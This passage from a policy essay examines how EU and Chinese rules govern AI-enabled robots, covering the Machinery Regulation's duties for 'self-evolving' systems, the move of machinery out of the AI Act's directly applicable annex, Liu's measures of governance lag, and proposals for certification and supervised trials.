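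Whether it does depends on the word "self-evolving", which is not in the regulation's list of definitions. The word could mean only systems that keep learning at work, or it could include any model whose behaviour came from training. Most robots run frozen models, so the narrower reading would exempt nearly all of them. The Commission should settle this before January.

For robots that do count as self-evolving, the regulation has several specific rules:

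- The robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Its manufacturer must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves.
- Its safety software must record data on its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

All machines must also be able to log new versions of safety software for five years. Only national authorities can demand these records under the regulation, so an injured visitor has to rely on liability law. A company that keeps logs for a year satisfies both the regulation and the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months, though Perlo and colleagues see a contradiction between the two. Their more serious complaint is that the regulation requires correction to be possible "at all times" without specifying whether that means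 a stop button, a software update or a person steering remotely.

National authorities have strong powers once a robot is on sale. They can evaluate it, order corrections, and withdraw or recall it. These powers extend to robots that meet every requirement but still present a risk. National law sets the penalties. Authorities have much less control over updates. Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A planned update therefore does not count, however much it changes the robot's behaviour.

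The regulation also bars member states from keeping a compliant robot off the market because of hazards the regulation covers, but they can make rules to protect people where the robot works.

### Why machinery left the AI Act

The EU's AI Act would have added duties on training data, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting for high-risk AI in machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A of the Act's first annex, where those duties apply directly, to Section B, where almost none do. The European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

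The Commission must now write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block but not amend. The duties must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions to carry over. The list includes the technical requirements for high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, but omits the Act's duties for organisations that use such systems. Those duties would have required a hospital to assign competent people to oversee the robot and to inform staff before using it.

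Industry had argued that companies would otherwise pay twice to prove the same thing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes a concern that the AI safety component would be assessed under the AI Act and the whole machine under machinery law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is an upper limit from an interested party. The AI Act already let manufacturers include its requirements in the assessment required by product law, so they had to follow two sets of rules but did not necessarily need two full assessments. Still, following two sets of guidance and standards can cost a small robot maker a lot, even if a single assessor checks both.

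The German machinery association VDMA had wanted both the move and a narrower definition of "safety component". Its proposed wording would have excluded any component that a product needs to function, so a learned controller that both steers a robot and avoids people could have been exempt from the high-risk duties. Lawmakers narrowed the definition but did not adopt that exclusion.

Trade unions object that the law removed protections before their replacements existed. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage. The driver stops just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. Manufacturers may use standards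 written under the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

Their account of the gap needs two corrections. They write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but its rules on self-evolving systems would require a record of the forklift's safety decisions if its detector counts as self-evolving. The move to Section B also caused only part of the delay. The AI Act's duties for products were originally due in August 2027, and the same amending law postponed them to August 2028 even for products that stayed in Section A, so machines would have waited until then without the move.

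The unions have a stronger case about what happens afterwards. Under Section A, the duties would have started automatically, but under Section B they depend on the Commission finishing a strong enough delegated act on time. The AI Act also generally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if product law requires outside assessment, so which machines the 2028 duties cover may depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unclear.

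Machinery law also focuses on bodily harm. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that this law was not designed for AI that affects work pace, assigns tasks or monitors staff. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to avoid a machine-determined work rate, but it offers little protection against a robot that reports how often each porter rests.

Much of the detail will come from standards bodies, where companies have more time and money to take part than unions or patients do. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that lawmakers drafting the Machinery Regulation cut the categories needing outside assessment from 25 to six, and blames lobbying. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how EU AI standards are made. Publishing who proposed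 each change would be an easy first step.

### China's standards for humanoid robots

China has begun with technical standards for the robots themselves. On 28 February 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry released a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, writes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that the system sets priorities in six areas.

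Common standards could help overseers anywhere. If every manufacturer measured contact force or stopping distance the same way, a hospital could compare robots without repeating each test. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so its standards may shape machines that other countries import. But standards don't give an overseer the power to enter a warehouse or stop a fleet, and Liu notes that China's standard system does not require regular reports on where robots work or how they affect jobs. China does regulate some software updates directly. According to Perlo and colleagues, officials announced rules on over-the-air updates for automated vehicles because companies could use the updates to conceal defects.

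### Measuring how far governments fall behind

Liu argues that the main danger is the delay between a change in how companies use robots and an effective public response. He calls this delay governance lag and divides it into three parts.

| Lag | What it measures | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Time until robot use and its effects on tasks become reliably visible, and the share of robots covered by reports | Months before anyone outside knows that robots have taken over the night deliveries |
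| Institutional | Time from a verified signal to a substantive response | Weeks from that report to a formal review |
| Distributive | Time from a measurable effect on pay, hours or regional jobs to support for those affected | A year before porters with fewer shifts get retraining |

The response period ends only when there is a new enforceable duty, a formal review, a funded programme or delivered support, so a public statement or a preliminary consultation is not enough.

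Liu's main concern is work, but a safety regulator can also use Liu's measure of institutional lag. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation 25 days after the first violation that Waymo knows of, so the lag by Liu's definition was at most 25 days. But the agency was still examining further violations more than a year later. An agency can score well on this measure by starting a review quickly, so overseers should also record how long the dangerous behaviour takes to stop.

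Liu proposes shortening the lags with standard reports on robot use, duties for every company that controls part of the system, automatic triggers for action, and funds to support affected workers. In his warehouse example, a review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. A review also starts if one platform controls over half of the automated capacity in a regional market.

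Liu calls these thresholds illustrative, and the percentages can be misleading. A warehouse that goes from 10 robot hours a week to 13 passes the 20% threshold, but one that goes from 10,000 to 11,500 does not. A minimum number of hours would fix that, but a company could still split its operations to stay below it. Liu also concedes that there is little data on general-purpose robots, so his claim that governments are falling behind is more a forecast than a finding. The reports he wants would be useful even if that forecast turned out to be wrong.

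### Certifying robots without freezing their design

Perlo and colleagues propose that national bodies certify robots before public use. Each robot would have a "model card" stating how its developer trained it, how it scored on safety benchmarks, where it is meant to work and what safeguards it has. The law could then confine the robot to that domain, and auditors could check the developer. Requirements would rise with the risk, so a children's toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine. Perlo and colleagues leave open whether a national laboratory or private companies would do the testing.

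One proposal on liability is for the law to name a responsible company, as Britain does for self-driving cars. Under the same proposal, lawmakers would also decide when a manufacturer is liable for inadequate training or for failing to issue a safety update. Prohibiting the robot is one of the proposed options where nobody could step in during an emergency.

The usual objection to early rules, that they lock in the wrong design, has some merit. US vehicle standards were written for vehicles with drivers, so in 2020 the company Nuro needed exemptions to run a small delivery vehicle without side mirrors or a windscreen, even though it had no room for people. Certification tests written for today's robot arms could fit later robots just as poorly.

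But the objection applies to some rules more than others. Liu's reports on robot use and the duties to name a responsible company, report incidents and state where a robot may work do not depend on whether the robot has wheels or legs, or on how its controller learns. Governments can introduce these measures early at little risk. Benchmark scores and numerical triggers are more likely to be wrong, so the law should make them easy to revise.

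The Machinery Regulation shows how such revision can work and how slow it can be. The Commission can add a category of machine to the list of those that need outside assessment, or remove one, after considering accident data and uncertainty about the risks. Member states have to supply those data only every five years. A company that updates its robots every six weeks would release 43 versions in that time. Revision can also weaken protection, so a regulator that relaxes a rule should publish its evidence.

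Supervised trials also let regulators learn from real use before they write permanent rules. Under the 2026 changes, member states may let companies test AI-enabled machinery and vehicles in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the authority. By August 2027, every state must also have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme for developing and testing systems under supervision. Machinery will benefit from the sandbox rules only once the new AI duties are part of machinery law, so the real-world tests may come first.

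Such trials have limits in a hospital. The AI Act's conditions for real-world testing include informed consent from test subjects, which would be hard to get from everyone who walks down a corridor. The Act also limits tests to six months initially, so a trial may end just as staff have adapted to the robot. The plan should keep enough porters on the rota to take over every delivery the day the trial ends, so that the authority stays free to refuse.
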